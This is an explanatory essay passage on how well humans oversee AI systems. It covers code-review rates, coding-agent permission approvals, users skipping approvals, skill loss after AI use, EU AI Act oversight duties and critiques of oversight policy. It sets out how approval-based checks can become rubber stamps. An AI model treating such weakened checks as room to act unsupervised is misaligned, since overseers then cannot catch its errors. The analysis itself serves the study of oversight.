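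Public code shows a similar but less certain trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code account for most of the gap.

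Using AI to review code does not remove the human work. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers who responded about AI-generated review comments said they check whether the comments are valid. The survey found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties of AI-driven volume.

### What an approval rate can show

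Coding agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company presents this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, and uses it to argue for a mode that replaces most requests with automated checks. Anthropic sells the product, and it acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

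Like any rate of agreement with an AI, the 97% doesn't measure how well people review, or whether they review at all. If 20 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a user who approves 97% of the requests rejects 30, which could include all of the harmful ones or none.

An approval rate does set an upper limit on the catch rate, because nobody can catch more errors than they reject requests:

highest possible catch rate = share of requests rejected ÷ share of requests that are harmful

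A user who rejected 3% of requests could have caught every harmful one if at most 3% were harmful, but no more than 30% of them if 10% were harmful. To know how well its reviewers are doing, an organisation therefore needs to estimate the error rate, which it could do by having someone examine a random sample of approved requests in detail.

The same caution applies to silent approvals in code review, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. The stronger reason for concern at the company is that each reviewer's load doubled while the median number of reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

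Experienced users often stop approving each step. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's article on an Anthropic study of how people use the agent. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reports that the share is over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. The most experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

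These users seem to have moved from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in. This could be an improvement, because a person who reads one important step closely may catch more errors than someone who clicks through fifty. But people interrupt for many reasons, such as changing their mind about the task, and the figures don't show how many interruptions stopped a mistake. Experienced users may also give an agent harder work, where it needs more correction.

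### Whether people keep the skill to object

The screeners in Allegheny County could compare the score with their own judgement because they had practised without it. If people lose that practice, they may lose the ability to catch errors even when they have the time and the records.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a GPT-4o chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

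Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this drop was on fake items; people recognised real ones about as well as before.

Rani and colleagues conclude that the dialogues may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term, but another of their results weakens this conclusion. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before using the chatbot. Their accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a plausible range from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. A lasting loss of skill should show up at the start of a session as well as at the end. The larger fall at the end might reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that fades between sessions.

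The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either change. Participants might, for example, have become bored by the third session. It also can't show how people respond to a chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers had removed the 6 of 55 news items that the system misjudged. The study provides better evidence that people learned nothing lasting from a month of persuasive, mostly accurate dialogue. They changed 81% of their wrong judgements after talking with the chatbot, but started later sessions no better at the task.

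A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs that experienced doctors may have lost skill after they began working with AI. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

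The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. But the study didn't assign patients or doctors to the two periods at random. Once the AI was available, doctors may have chosen certain kinds of patient for it, which would have changed the mix of patients examined without it. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients. The centres also became busier, going from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Hurried doctors might have found fewer growths even if their skill hadn't declined.

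Neither study measured how often people catch an AI's errors. A doctor who finds fewer growths when working alone would probably also notice fewer of the ones the AI misses.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

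- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

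The provision on automation bias requires only awareness. In the experiments on warnings, telling people that an AI makes mistakes sometimes helped and sometimes had no clear effect, so awareness alone may not change much. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors, and an organisation could meet its wording with an overseer who can reject an output but has no separate information to judge it by. Because oversight must be effective, regulators and courts could still demand more.

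These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

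In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. His two main objections are that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting bad recommendations and correcting for bias, and that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm, and when something goes wrong, that person can get the blame instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

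Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The Allegheny County study is the best available evidence against his first objection, since it shows front-line staff making up for a faulty tool under real conditions. It also gives some support to the second, because the screeners judged individual cases well but this did not fix the tool. The county could have kept displaying wrong scores for as long as staff quietly worked around them. Each override protects one family, so someone also has to collect the overrides and look for what they have in common.

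Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but concludes that institutions should supervise them better. His proposals, published in 2023 as "institutionalised distrust", include limited terms, decisions by more than one person and public justification. Defenders of the AI Act can add that it also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check the quality of their data and meet standards of accuracy, so an overseer is meant to be one safeguard among several.

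Green's worry about blame is most convincing when the overseer has no fair chance to check the AI's work. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up each case, so it was reasonable to hold him responsible. It is less fair to blame a programmer who misses a defect while approving twice as many changes as a year ago to meet a target someone else set.

His demand for evidence in advance is hard to meet in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a field trial that deliberately gave child-welfare staff wrong scores would be unethical, and they could study the question only because of an accident. An agency could test its staff on past cases with known outcomes and some altered scores. But screeners may behave differently when they know that no child is at risk, and a paper record would leave out the phone call that may have helped them most.
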